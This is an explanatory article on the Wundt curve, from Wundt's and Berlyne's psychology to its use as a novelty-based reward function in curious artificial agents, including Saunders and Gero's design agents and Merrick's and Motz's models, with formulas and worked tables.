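# The Wundt curve as a reward function in curious artificial agents

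## What is the Wundt curve, and what did Berlyne use it to explain?

The Wundt curve is an inverted-U relation between stimulation and pleasure. As a stimulus becomes stronger or more unusual, its pleasantness rises to a peak and then falls, sometimes so far that the stimulus becomes unpleasant. The curve is named after Wilhelm Wundt, the German psychologist who described it in 1874 for the intensity of sensations. In the 1960s and early 1970s, Daniel Berlyne, a British and Canadian psychologist who studied curiosity and the arts, applied it to novelty, complexity and uncertainty. Designers of artificial agents (programs or robots that observe their surroundings and choose actions) later used the curve as a reward function. Such an agent gets the most reward for encountering things that are moderately new to it, and less reward, or a penalty, for things that are very new.

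Such a penalty might make an agent careful, like a wary animal that keeps its distance from an object it has never seen. Or it might only save the agent time by turning it away from things it can't make sense of, whether or not they are dangerous. The two can look alike from the outside because the agent backs off either way. Wundt and Berlyne wrote about people and animals, but their interpretations of the falling side of the curve are relevant to deciding between these two possibilities.

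### Wundt's observation about intensity

Wundt studied the feeling that accompanies a simple sensation such as warmth or a taste. In *Computational Curiosity*, Wu (2015) summarises Wundt's idea as a theory of the "optimal level of stimulation", which relates the intensity of a stimulus to its hedonic tone. Hedonic tone, also called hedonic value, is how pleasant (positive) or unpleasant (negative) a stimulus is.

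Bath water illustrates the curve. Water at skin temperature produces hardly any feeling. Warmer water is pleasant, hotter water less so, and scalding water hurts. Plotted against temperature, hedonic value starts near zero, rises to a peak, then falls and eventually drops below zero. Just past the peak, extra heat makes the bath less pleasant, but the bather still prefers it to no bath. The water itself becomes a reason to get out only once hedonic value is negative. Wundt also warned that a given sensation doesn't always produce the same feeling, because many other things affect how a person feels.

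In the bath example, the unpleasant end of the curve is also where injury occurs. This is common with intensity, since very loud sounds damage hearing and very bright light damages the eye. Novelty has no such built-in link to harm, because even something completely unfamiliar can be harmless. So when Berlyne applied the curve to novelty instead of intensity, he needed a separate explanation for why it falls.

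### Berlyne's extension to novelty

Berlyne began by asking why animals explore. A common belief in the 1930s and 1940s was that animals act to meet biological needs, such as getting food or avoiding injury. Freud, and the neo-behaviourists after him, held that behaviour serves to keep stimulation and excitement low. Neither idea explained exploration well. Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y exploración*, the Spanish translation of a 1966 article in *Science*, describes hungry rats that inspect something new before they eat, and monkeys that worked for up to 19 hours on end to open a door and see into the next room.

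Berlyne sorted the properties of stimuli into three classes to explain what attracts this kind of attention. Psychophysical properties, such as brightness and loudness, depend on physical energy. Ecological properties connect a stimulus with things that help or harm the organism. Collative properties, which include novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity, depend on comparing (collating) a stimulus with other stimuli, present or past. By Berlyne's criteria, as Wu lists them, a stimulus is more novel the less often and less recently the animal has encountered it, and the less it resembles what the animal has encountered before.

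Novelty affects pleasure through arousal, the degree to which an organism is awake, alert or excited. Researchers can measure arousal through electrical brain activity, skin conductance, muscle tension or pupil width. Berlyne's laboratory recorded skin responses while people looked at pictures. The responses shrank as a picture became familiar, an example of habituation, and grew with surprise, complexity and incongruity. Berlyne therefore combined these properties into a single measure, arousal potential, which is how strongly a stimulus arouses an organism through its novelty, complexity, uncertainty or intensity. Hedonic value follows the Wundt curve as arousal potential rises. Too little arousal potential causes boredom, too much causes aversion or withdrawal, and organisms explore when it is between these extremes.

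According to Sheldon (1969), several authors had proposed an optimum level of novelty to reconcile two sets of findings about animals. Many laboratory studies implied that animals usually approach what is new, while many field studies suggested that they usually avoid it. Berlyne also applied the curve to art, predicting in 1971 that people would prefer moderately complex works to very simple or very complex ones. Many later studies support that prediction, according to *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation*, although findings across the literature conflict on the direction of the relationship between complexity and preference.

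Berlyne thought the ideal amount of stimulation, where the curve peaks, varied markedly with personality, culture, bodily state and experience. He cited work on infants in which the preferred complexity of a checkerboard rose with age. Eight-week-olds looked longest at a board of middling complexity, while 20-week-olds preferred one with 24 squares on each side.

### The rats in the noisy room

An experiment in which rats happened to be housed in different conditions gave Berlyne a reason to tie the inverted U to arousal. Some of the rats had to live next to a room full of loud mechanical counters, and the rest went into a quieter room that became free soon afterwards. On training days each rat first spent 30 minutes in a box with no levers, where a stimulus came on once a minute and so became familiar. Two levers then appeared for 15 minutes. Pressing a lever either brightened the light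 or sounded a buzzer for one second, so some rats worked for the familiar stimulus and others for a new one. Rats from the quiet room pressed more for the new stimulus, while rats from the noisy room pressed more for the familiar one.

Berlyne explained the reversal with three assumptions. The first was that noise had left the second group more aroused. The second was that the reward value of a stimulus is an inverted-U function of how much it raises arousal. The third was that a stimulus raises arousal more when it is more novel and when the animal is already more aroused. A new light would then raise a calm rat's arousal by close to the most rewarding amount, and an agitated rat's by more than that.

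A follow-up experiment tested this with methamphetamine, a stimulant, and changes of light as the reward. In a 15-minute training session, rats that had received only salt water pressed a lever on average 11.7 times for the novel light and 4.8 times for the familiar one. Rats given methamphetamine pressed 3.9 times for the novel light and 9.0 times for the familiar one. The same reversal appeared on test days, when the levers had no effect.

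These results fit the falling arm well, and they didn't involve danger, since the reward was a light that changed for a moment. They are less informative about the part of the curve below zero, because a rat would press less for the novel light whether it found the light unpleasant or merely less rewarding.

### A reward system and an aversion system

In *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971), Berlyne proposed a mechanism for the curve. He drew on brain-stimulation research showing that animals work to switch on a current at some brain sites and to switch it off at others. From this he inferred two systems with opposite effects, and he derived the inverted U from them.

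1. Arousal potential activates a reward system, which produces pleasure. This system has a low threshold, so even mild stimulation sets it going. Its activity climbs and then levels off at a ceiling.
2. Arousal potential also activates an aversion system, which produces displeasure. This system has a higher threshold, so it stays silent until stimulation is fairly strong. Then it climbs too, to a ceiling of its own.
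3. Hedonic value is the sum of the two, with aversion counting as negative.

Some invented numbers show how two rising curves can add up to one that rises and falls.

| Arousal potential | Reward system | Aversion system | Hedonic value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Moderate | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Fairly high | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| High | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Very high | 10 | −15 | −5 |

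Hedonic value peaks where aversion starts to grow faster than reward. It then falls, but the stimulus remains pleasant until the two systems are equally active and hedonic value reaches zero. Whether it reaches zero depends on the two systems' ceilings. If aversion in the table levelled off at 8 instead of 15, hedonic value would level off at 2, and even the strangest stimulus would be mildly pleasant. An inverted U can therefore fall after its peak without becoming aversive, so anyone who builds the curve into a machine has to choose whether to include an aversive region.

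### What makes the very new unpleasant

The two-system account describes when aversion sets in, but not what it is a response to. Berlyne attributed it mostly to overload and conflict. In the 1966 article, he argued that a nervous system copes best with a certain amount of information and challenge, and works less well under excessive demands or long monotony. He also suggested that all the collative properties affect motivation by setting off incompatible reactions at the same time. A strange object, for example, resembles several things and so prompts several conflicting responses, which is uncomfortable.

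That discomfort often leads an animal towards the object. Berlyne distinguished specific exploration, in which an animal or person seeks particular missing information, from diversive exploration, in which it seeks stimulation from any source to reach an agreeable level. He used the word curiosity only for the uncomfortable state behind specific exploration. In preliminary experiments, people saw a blurred picture and could press a key to replace it. A sharp version of the same picture was more rewarding than a sharp picture of something else, which suggests that people were partly seeking relief from uncertainty. The inverted U in the rat experiments concerned diversive exploration. In Berlyne's theory, an aversive state can therefore lead an animal to inspect an object rather than avoid it, although excessive arousal leads it to withdraw.

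When people rated pictures, they tended to call the patterns that drew specific exploration more "interesting" and those that drew diversive exploration more "pleasing". Builders of artificial agents often call the output of their curve "interest", although Berlyne's curve describes pleasantness.

Berlyne acknowledged that novel and strange objects can provoke terror and flight instead of exploration, but he did not use danger to explain why the curve turns down. He treated approach and flight as alternative ways to end the same disturbance, since an animal can investigate the object until it becomes familiar, or leave. The response depends on how disturbing the object is, how excited the animal already is, and the animal's temperament. Berlyne also counted fear as a cause of arousal, along with hunger, pain and noise, all of which make people less willing to seek out the new or complex.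 A frightened person is already far along the curve, so a little novelty is enough to take them past the peak.

In Berlyne's account, an animal can withdraw from something new without judging that it might be harmful. He defined exploration as contact with biologically neutral stimuli, which seem neither beneficial nor harmful in themselves, and he placed harm among the ecological properties, separate from novelty. He also cited a bird that risks its life by approaching a strange and possibly dangerous object. Wu reports that William James had earlier regarded curiosity and fear as close relatives, with fear turning an animal away from the risks of the unfamiliar. James thus explained withdrawal by risk, whereas Berlyne explained it by too much stimulation, which makes any protection from predators a side effect. Wu similarly concludes from the psychology that the choice to explore or avoid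 is "driven by emotional comfort".

### The Yerkes–Dodson law is a different curve

The Wundt curve can be confused with the Yerkes–Dodson law, another inverted U in psychology, which goes back to a 1908 study of mice by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson. The Yerkes–Dodson law relates arousal to performance. A drowsy student does badly in an examination, an alert one does better, and a panicking one does badly again. The Wundt curve describes how much someone likes a stimulus, which can differ from how well they perform, since a person may work well under a pressure they hate. The Yerkes–Dodson relation also changes with the task, and for simple or well-practised tasks, performance may keep improving as arousal rises. When an artificial agent uses the Wundt curve as a reward, the curve affects what the agent seeks out, but this does not imply that the agent performs worse when it meets something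 very new.

### Reward and prediction error in artificial agents

Many such agents learn through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its choices to increase the total reward it expects from the present and later steps. A program learning to cross a maze might receive 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, with no instructions about which way to turn.

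If the exit is far away, that program may wander for a long time without any reward to learn from. One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience, such as a small bonus for entering corridors it has seldom visited. The Wundt curve is a rule for setting the size of that bonus from a measure of novelty. A common measure is prediction error, the difference between what the agent expected to observe and what it observed. If a robot expects a wall two metres ahead and its sensor reads five, the error is three metres. Prediction error can stand in for novelty because familiar things are usually easier to predict. It is an imperfect measure, since some familiar things, such as coin tosses, are still unpredictable.

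Yanagisawa and Honda (2025), in *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*, derive an inverted U from prediction error alone. In their theoretical model, the pleasure of curiosity depends on information gain, which is how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Larger errors change beliefs more, and with ordinary bell-shaped probability distributions the gain would grow without limit. Yanagisawa and Honda add a flat background of noise, so that an observation extremely far from what the observer expected carries no usable information and leaves beliefs unchanged. As the error grows, the gain then rises, peaks and falls back towards zero. It cannot go below zero, because their measure of belief change is never negative. In this model, which does not account for harm, very strange observations give the observer no pleasure but are never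 unpleasant.

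## How is the curve turned into a reward?

An agent built on the Wundt curve computes its reward in two steps. Its novelty detector compares a new input with past experience and scores the difference. Its hedonic function then converts that novelty score into a hedonic value. Wu's *Computational Curiosity* draws the same two steps from Berlyne's psychology and calls the rules at the two ends of the curve "Avoidance of Boredom" and "Avoidance of Anxiety". Despite the second name, the reward for a very new input may be negative, close to zero or clearly positive, depending on a few constants in the hedonic function and on the scale of the novelty scores.

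### Measuring novelty

Rob Saunders and John Gero, whose curious design agents of 2001 began this line of work, scored novelty with a self-organising map. The map is a grid of prototypes. Each prototype is a list of numbers, the same length as the agent's input, that represents a typical example of something the agent has met. When an input arrives, the program finds the nearest prototype and uses the distance to it as the novelty score. It then moves that prototype and its neighbours on the grid a little towards the input.

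Suppose the only inputs are the width and height of an object, and the nearest prototype is at (3, 4). An object measuring (6, 8) is 5 units away, so it scores 5. If the update moves the prototype a tenth of the way toward the object, the same object will score 4.5 next time.

The score depends on how the program represents the input. *Modeling social creativity with large-scale multi-agent systems* (Motz, 2025) reports that Saunders's image-making agents ran an edge detector on each 32-by-32 colour image and passed only the resulting black-and-white outlines to the map. Two pictures with the same outlines but different colours would therefore be equally novel.

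Distance to a prototype measures resemblance. It doesn't directly register how long ago the agent last met something similar, which was one of Berlyne's criteria for novelty. Many designers add this with a model of habituation that J. C. Stanley published in 1976. In the form that Merrick (2008), in *Modeling Motivation for Adaptive Nonplayer Characters in Dynamic Computer Game Worlds*, gives it, the novelty N of a stimulus changes over time according to

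τ × dN/dt = α(N₀ − N) − S

N₀ is the novelty of a stimulus the agent has never met, and is usually 1. S is 1 while the stimulus is present and 0 while it is absent. During exposure, S lowers N. Afterwards, the term α(N₀ − N) raises N back towards N₀, quickly at first and then more slowly. A larger τ slows both changes. With Merrick's α of 1.05, novelty under constant exposure settles at about 0.05 rather than zero.

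Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro's *A Real-Time Novelty Detector for a Mobile Robot* combined habituation with a map that learns what is normal from a robot's sonar scans. The detector highlights scans that don't fit the map, and features the robot rarely meets regain their novelty over time. In their *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis*, a robot turned towards whichever stimulus scored highest. The score lacked the Wundt curve's falling arm, so the robot always turned towards the most novel stimulus.

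Merrick's game characters also use a habituated map, but its inputs are changes rather than scenes. When a character lifts a pickaxe, for example, the input records one more pickaxe in its inventory and one fewer in view. *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning* (Merrick, 2010) replaced the fixed grid with a network that adds a prototype whenever no existing one is close enough to the input. Each new prototype starts at full novelty, and separate constants set how fast novelty falls during exposure and how fast it returns.

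Motz needed a method that took less computation, because each of the simulation's hundreds of agents would otherwise have had to train its own map. Each agent keeps a collection of images that it made or received from others. ResNet-18, a pretrained image-recognition network, turns every image into a list of features. The novelty score is the average distance from the new image to its k nearest neighbours in the collection, divided by the standard deviation of those distances. An automatic rule chooses k. Because of the division, an image that is about equally far from all its neighbours scores higher than one with the same average distance but very uneven distances.

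The choice of features also matters. ResNet-18 processes an image in successive layers, and Motz found that two very different pictures produced almost indistinguishable activity in the third and fourth. With features from those layers, the detector would have registered little difference between most images. The earliest layers preserve more detail, but using them would have required too much computation and tied novelty to individual pixels, so Motz took the features from layer two.

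*Mathematics of Motivated Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Robot Soccer Head Behaviour* (Fountain, 2013) used prediction error as the score for a soccer robot that must decide where to look. The program predicts which state will follow each action and corrects its model afterwards, so the score falls if the robot keeps repeating an action in the same situation.

These detectors can give opposite results for the same input. If an agent watches a coin being tossed repeatedly, a habituated map soon treats the coin as familiar, since heads and tails both match prototypes that have lost their novelty. A predictor's error stays high however long the agent watches. Even if two agents had the same hedonic function, the coin could be dull for the one with a map and lie on the falling arm of the curve for the one with a predictor.

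### Reward minus punishment

Saunders and Gero's hedonic function subtracts one sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, climbs and levels off) from another. This is the same structure as Berlyne's pair of reward and aversion systems. The 2022 survey *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* also explains the curve by two opposed systems, but calls the second an "anxiety aversion system".

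The general formula is

H(N) = A / (1 + e^(−k(N − n₁))) − B / (1 + e^(−m(N − n₂)))

The fraction with A is the reward, and the fraction with B is the punishment. A and B are the maxima of the two sigmoids, k and m are their slopes, and n₁ and n₂ are their thresholds, where each sigmoid reaches half its maximum. The punishment has the higher threshold.

Kathryn Merrick and Mary Lou Maher adapted this function for computer-game characters. In Merrick's settings, both maxima are 1, both slopes are 10, and the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.5. The formula uses 2N instead of N, so the scale runs from 0 to 2. The curve peaks at a value of 0.99 in the middle of this scale and falls to about 0.007 at either end.

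Stanley's equation and this hedonic function together determine how the reward changes when a character experiences the same event repeatedly. The figures below assume unbroken exposure and τ = 3.3, the smaller of Merrick's two time constants.

| Time steps of exposure | Novelty N | Hedonic value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
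| 5 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The event starts at the far end of the curve's falling side, passes the peak after about two steps, and produces almost no reward by the tenth. The calculation doesn't include the event's effect on the character, so a harmful event and a harmless one would become familiar at the same rate, and either would produce nearly the maximum reward after two steps.

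Merrick suggests that the low interest in highly novel experiences "can be thought of as caution in unfamiliar situations", and the low interest in familiar ones as boredom. With these settings the two are hard to tell apart, because an entirely new event gets a reward of about 0.007 and a thoroughly familiar one about 0.017. Both rewards are only slightly above zero, so the character has little reason to approach either event and no reason to flee.

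Other constants change the shape of the curve. *Modelling Motivation for Experience-Based Attention Focus in Reinforcement Learning* (Merrick, 2007) plots several alternatives, none of which goes below zero. With both maxima still at 1, a slope of 5 produces a gentle hill that peaks at 0.85, and a slope of 30 produces a plateau with steep sides. If the slope stays at 10 and the thresholds move out to 0.1 and 1.9, even the most novel event gets a reward of 0.27. If the thresholds move in to 0.9 and 1.1, the peak drops to 0.46.

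### A worked example

Motz's version does go below zero for most agents. It uses cumulative Gaussians, which are S-shaped curves like the ones above but derived from the bell curve, and it gives the punishment an extra weight, a:

H(x) = R(x) − aP(x)

The novelty score x runs from 0 to 1. Both curves have a spread of 0.15, and a is 1.2. Each agent has a preferred novelty, p, which the program draws at random from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.155. The reward threshold is p − 0.2, but never lower than 0.1. The punishment threshold is p + 0.2, but never higher than 0.9. An agent with p = 0.5 has thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7.

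| Novelty x | Reward R(x) | Weighted punishment 1.2P(x) | Hedonic value H(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.09 | −0.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.17 | −0.17 |

Reward peaks at a novelty of about 0.49, slightly below p because of the extra weight on the punishment. Above the peak, reward falls as novelty rises, but it stays positive until about 0.845. Reward therefore falls over about half the scale but is negative over less than a sixth of it.

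The reward for one image at the peak also more than offsets the penalties for four of the strangest possible images. Over most of the scale, you can't tell from the hedonic value which side of the peak an image is on. A fairly familiar image with a score of 0.26 and a rather strange one with a score of 0.7 both have a hedonic value of 0.40.

### Indifference and aversion

At very high novelty both sigmoids level off, and H approaches the maximum reward minus the maximum punishment. In Motz's formula that is 1 − 1.2, so H cannot fall below −0.2. Motz describes the responses as ranging from −1 (maximum aversion) to 1, but a minimum of −1 would require a = 2 instead of 1.2.

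If a were 1, H would never be negative. The punishment would then be the reward curve shifted to the right, and shifting a rising curve to the right lowers it at every point. The strangest image would earn 0.02, as much as the most familiar one. The same reasoning applies to Merrick's game characters, whose two sigmoids have equal maxima and equal slopes. A curve like this makes the agent indifferent to very new things rather than averse to them, because their reward is close to zero but never negative. If the slopes differ, a steeper punishment can overtake the reward and cause a shallow dip below zero.

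Even with a = 1.2, H never becomes negative for some of Motz's agents. Motz plots the curve of one agent with a preferred novelty of 0.855 and a reward threshold of 0.655. Its punishment threshold would be 1.055, but the formula caps it at 0.9. At the top of the novelty scale, the weighted punishment is therefore only 0.90, and H is still 0.09. The cap also lowers the novelty at which H peaks to about 0.76, well below the assigned preference of 0.855.

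The same happens to any agent whose preferred novelty is above about 0.655, which is one standard deviation above the mean, so roughly one agent in six never finds novelty aversive. By contrast, an agent with a preferred novelty of 0.313, another of Motz's examples, gets negative values when novelty is about 0.66 or higher.

Some designers penalize familiarity rather than extreme novelty. Fountain's function adds a constant of −1 to a reward with a maximum of 1.5 and subtracts a punishment with a maximum of 0.5. The thresholds are prediction errors of 50 and 200. The calculated value is −0.99 when the robot predicts everything correctly, rises to about 0.5 at an error of 125, and falls back to zero at 300, when the input is very strange. Merrick's robot study also uses a curve that is lowest for very familiar observations.

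### Ranking and sign

The effect of a negative value also depends on how the agent uses it. In Saunders's simulation of image-making agents, which Motz extended, an agent replaces its current image when another has a higher hedonic value. Only the order of the values matters for that choice, so an agent choosing between −0.17 and −0.05 picks the same image as it would if the values were 0.83 and 0.95.

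The level of the hedonic value matters when the program compares it with a fixed threshold. Motz's agents keep a running average of their hedonic values, in which the newest value counts for 65%. When the average drops below a boredom threshold, the agent fetches an image from a shared store. Very strange and very dull images both lower the average, so a run of either can trigger a fetch.

*Achieving Creative Behavior Using Curious Learning Agents* describes a third use, in which the hedonic value helps to select which examples of its occupants' behaviour a meeting room should learn from. For game characters, the same paper uses the value directly as the reward for reinforcement learning.

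Both the ranking and the sign of rewards affect a reinforcement learner. It favours the course of action with the highest expected total reward over time. Sign matters because the agent receives zero once a task is over, and many programs also use zero as the starting estimate for actions the agent hasn't tried.

Suppose a very strange corridor ten steps long leads to a goal worth 1, and staying outside earns nothing. If each step earns 0.007, as at the top of Merrick's scale, the agent should walk through. If each step instead carries a penalty of 0.17, the penalties total 1.7, and an agent that does not discount later rewards does better to stay out. This assumes that the corridor remains strange throughout. With a habituating detector, the penalty could disappear after the first few steps.

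A Lego robot in Merrick's study never moved when its interest curve had no aversion to low novelty. The robot always took the action with the highest estimated value, and its estimates for untried postures started at zero. Its interest in the starting posture fell to a very small positive number, so staying put still had a higher estimated value than trying something else. Adding an aversion to the very familiar solved the problem by making the reward for staying put negative.

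### Why the scale of the scores matters

An input's position on the curve depends on how its novelty score compares with the two thresholds. Habituated novelty automatically stays between 0 and 1, so a designer can set the thresholds in advance. Distances and prediction errors have no standard range. Most of Motz's raw scores fell between 0.1 and 0.2, with occasional outliers. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, nearly all of these scores would lie on the curve's rising arm, and the agent would favour the most novel image available.

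Motz therefore rescales the scores. The program stores the last 10,000 scores and finds their 1st and 99th percentiles, the values that 1% and 99% of them fall below. It subtracts the 1st percentile from each new score and divides the result by the gap between the two percentiles. It then sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The program updates the percentiles every three steps, except during the first five steps.

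The next table applies this to the agent with p = 0.5. The percentiles are invented, but the lower pair matches the range Motz reports.

| Raw score | H without scaling | H with percentiles at 0.1 and 0.2 | H with percentiles at 0.1 and 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.17 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

Without scaling, an image with a raw score of 0.20 is mildly attractive to the agent. With scaling, its appeal also depends on the range of other recent scores. The same image is maximally aversive when the 99th percentile of those scores is 0.2 and close to ideal when it rises to 0.3, even though the agent's preferred novelty hasn't changed.

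Motz's window always places about one recent score in a hundred at the top of the scale, even when none of the images is very unusual. After a long run of near-identical images, a slightly different one can score 1 and be penalized. Conversely, a steady supply of very strange images raises the 99th percentile until images that used to be penalized lie near the peak of the curve. Because scores are capped at 1, all extreme images also get the same reward. With the 99th percentile at 0.2, raw scores of 0.2 and 20 both get −0.17.

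Fixed thresholds avoid this drift but create a different problem when the novelty score is prediction error. Fountain's function crosses zero at an error of about 57. As the model improves, the same actions produce smaller errors and move down the rising side of the curve. Once every error is below about 57, everything the robot does earns a negative intrinsic reward.

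## What did Saunders and Gero's curious design agents show?

Rob Saunders and John Gero, design researchers at the University of Sydney, built programs that judge their own designs by how interesting the designs are to the program. In the doctoral thesis *Curious Design Agents and Artificial Creativity*, Saunders explained that most earlier research had focused on software that recognises whether its products are useful. A curious design agent also checks whether a product is new to it, and chooses its next design action to try to make something novel.

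In these experiments, the Wundt curve kept each agent's search close to designs it already knew and divided groups of agents by taste. The results reveal something about boredom and confusion but little about danger, because no design could harm an agent.

### Agents that worked alone

The agent in *A Curious Design Agent* (2001) explored the patterns of a simulated Spirograph, a toy in which a pen sits in a small gear that rolls around a larger one. Linkola, Takala and Toivonen write in *Novelty-Seeking Multi-Agent Systems* that the agent compared each pattern, pixel by pixel, with the closest prototype in its self-organising map. The more novelty it found, the smaller the change it made to the toy's settings before drawing the next pattern.

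This rule suits the Spirograph because in some regions a tiny change of settings produces a completely different pattern, while in others large changes make almost no difference. The agent took small steps where novelty was high, so it spent more of its time in the varied regions.

Saunders and Gero applied the same idea to more practical problems. The agent in *Designing for Interest and Novelty* (2001) explored how crowd behaviour affects the performance of doorways. In *Curious agents and situated design evaluations* (2005), they used curious agents to assess how a curator had arranged an art gallery exhibition. Each agent learned as it went, so its evaluation depended on its own experience.

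### How *The Digital Clockwork Muse* works

Saunders and Gero's *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001) put groups of curious agents in contact with one another. Each agent evolves abstract pictures, much as the computer artist Karl Sims did. The program stores a picture as a formula that assigns a colour to every point. To make a new picture, it changes the formula or combines parts of two formulas.

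The agent's novelty detector is a self-organising map with 36 prototypes. It compares only the black-and-white outlines of pictures, on a grid of 32 by 32 pixels. Novelty scores range from 0 to 32.

The upper limit comes from the grid's 1,024 pixels. The straight-line distance between two black-and-white pictures that differ in d pixels is √d, so pictures that differ in every pixel are √1024 = 32 apart. The table converts the preferences used in the experiments into pixels. The conversion is approximate because a prototype blends several pictures and so contains shades of grey.

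| Preferred novelty | Pixels that differ from the nearest prototype | Share of the picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9 | 1% |
| 6 | 36 | 4% |
| 9 | 81 | 8% |
| 11 | 121 | 12% |
| 12 | 144 | 14% |
| 15 | 225 | 22% |
| 19 | 361 | 35% |

Two grids of random black and white pixels would differ in about half their pixels, giving a distance of nearly 23. An agent with a preferred novelty of 19 therefore seeks outlines that have little in common with any it has learned.

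Motz reproduces Saunders's algorithm. At each time step, an agent does the following:

1. It looks at the pictures that other agents have sent. It calculates a hedonic value for each one, adds the picture to its memory and sends feedback to the sender. If the value is high enough, it places the picture in a shared store called the domain.
2. It makes a new picture from its current one, evaluates it and adds it to memory too.
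3. If the new picture is interesting enough, it sends the picture to another agent.
4. Whenever a received or newly made picture has a higher hedonic value than the current one, it becomes the current picture.

Each agent uses the same hedonic function to evaluate its own pictures and those of other agents. An agent can add a picture to the domain only if another agent sent it. The sender earns credit when its picture receives positive feedback, and Saunders and Gero used this credit to study which agents a society would come to regard as creative.

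The falling arm acts in the fourth step. An agent with a preferred novelty of 11 might make a picture that scores 25. Even the nearest of its 36 prototypes matches the picture poorly, so the picture fits no category the map has learned. Because the picture's hedonic value is low, the agent keeps its current picture and starts the next attempt from there. A picture that scores 11 matches a known category more closely and can become the new starting point. The falling arm therefore keeps the search near what the agent can already classify.

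This limit moves as the agent gains experience. It also updates its map with the pictures it rejects, so if it keeps seeing pictures in an unfamiliar style, it may eventually accept one.

### The Law of Novelty

The system's name refers to *The Clockwork Muse* (1990) by the psychologist Colin Martindale, whose experiments contradicted some of Berlyne's predictions. Martindale argued that the search for novelty drives changes of style in the arts. To illustrate the pressure on artists, he imagined a Law of Novelty under which society ostracises anyone who repeats a word or deed.

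Saunders and Gero tested whether agents would ostracise one another without a law requiring it. They gave ten agents a preferred novelty of 11 and added agents with preferences of 3 and 19. The ten agents received an average of 5.57 credits each, while the added agents received none.

The two outsiders probably failed for opposite reasons. Pictures from the agent at 3 would have differed too little from what the majority had already seen, which puts them low on the rising arm, while pictures from the agent at 19 would have been too novel, far along the falling arm. If the majority had preferred the most novel pictures, they would still have ignored the agent at 3 but would have had good reason to credit the agent at 19, so only the exclusion of the agent at 19 depends on the falling arm.

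Martindale's law includes a penalty for repetition but none for excessive originality. Members of the simulated society also ignored work that was too new for them.

### Cliques and the remark about caution

In another experiment, Saunders and Gero put together two groups of agents, one with a preferred novelty of 6 and the other with a preferred novelty of 15. Except for a single credit exchanged between the groups, agents gave credit only within their own group. The population therefore divided into cliques, although the agents had no rule to favour their own group.

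Without the curve's falling arm, hedonic value would always rise with novelty, and the group at 6 would have given the more novel pictures from the group at 15 a high value. Because each group's curve peaks at a different level of novelty, either group's work can get a low value from the other.

When the preferences were closer together, at 9 and 12, the groups exchanged more credit. Most of it went from the bolder agents, which preferred 12, to the more conservative agents, which preferred 9. Saunders and Gero remarked that "erring on the side of caution" may be an advantage and called for more experiments.

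One possible explanation is that a picture tends to be more novel to its audience than to its maker, who has already seen the pictures it evolved from. Suppose a picture gains 3 points of novelty when it moves to an agent in the other group. A picture that scores 9 for its maker then scores 12 for the recipient, which is what the bolder group prefers. A picture that scores 12 for its maker scores 15 for an agent that prefers 9, well past the peak. An agent that aims for slightly less novelty would then reach a wider audience.

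Aiming a little below one's peers may help, but this advantage can't extend very far down the scale, since the agent at 3 in the earlier experiment got no more credit than the agent at 19.

The remark also uses "caution" in an unusual sense. A cautious animal holds back because an unfamiliar thing might hurt it. In this simulation, a cautious agent makes tamer pictures, and a bold one risks being ignored. Looking at a picture carries no risk, and the agent has already looked by the time the falling arm of the curve has any effect. In the algorithm that Motz reproduces, the agents' preferred novelty stays where the designers set it, so an agent that gets no credit can't learn to be more careful, though an observer adding up the credits can see that caution helps.

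### Why bolder agents made busier pictures

Saunders and Gero also measured the fractal dimension of the pictures, which describes how densely a pattern fills space. It ranges from 1 for a smooth line to 2 for a completely filled area. The fractal dimension rose by about 0.1 for each additional unit of preferred novelty, a rate that can continue for only about ten units within that range.

The hedonic function contains no term for complexity. The way the detector measures distance may be enough to explain why agents with a higher preferred novelty seemed to develop a taste for complex drawings. Two outline drawings with 50 edge pixels each can differ in at most 100 pixels, so they are never more than 10 units apart. To be 19 units apart, two drawings with equal numbers of edge pixels need at least 181 each. Simple drawings therefore can't differ enough to satisfy an agent that prefers very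 high novelty.

In this system, novelty and complexity may rise together partly because of how the program compares pictures. A detector that compared colours or lists of features might produce a weaker link between novelty and complexity, or none.

### Searching without a falling arm

Linkola and colleagues built a society of Spirograph-drawing agents that omits the hedonic function and maximises novelty, so no pattern can be rejected for being too strange. Each agent considers several small changes to its settings and picks the pattern that differs most from those in its memory. It then checks the pattern against a minimum standard. Other agents can veto the pattern if it is too familiar to them, and all the agents vote on which of the remaining candidates enters the domain.

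Saunders and Gero measured success by the average distance between each new pattern in the domain and the closest earlier one. This average was 1.14 for 200 patterns drawn at random and between 3.5 and 3.9 for societies of at least two agents. Larger societies produced more novel collections, but beyond about four agents they also needed more rounds to fill the domain, because more agents could veto each new pattern.

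These agents evidently didn't need a falling arm to search well. One reason may be that a Spirograph can produce only certain types of image, so an agent that always chose the most novel option could never end up with meaningless noise. The distance between any two patterns never exceeded about 4.5, so a falling arm that began at 5 would have had no effect.

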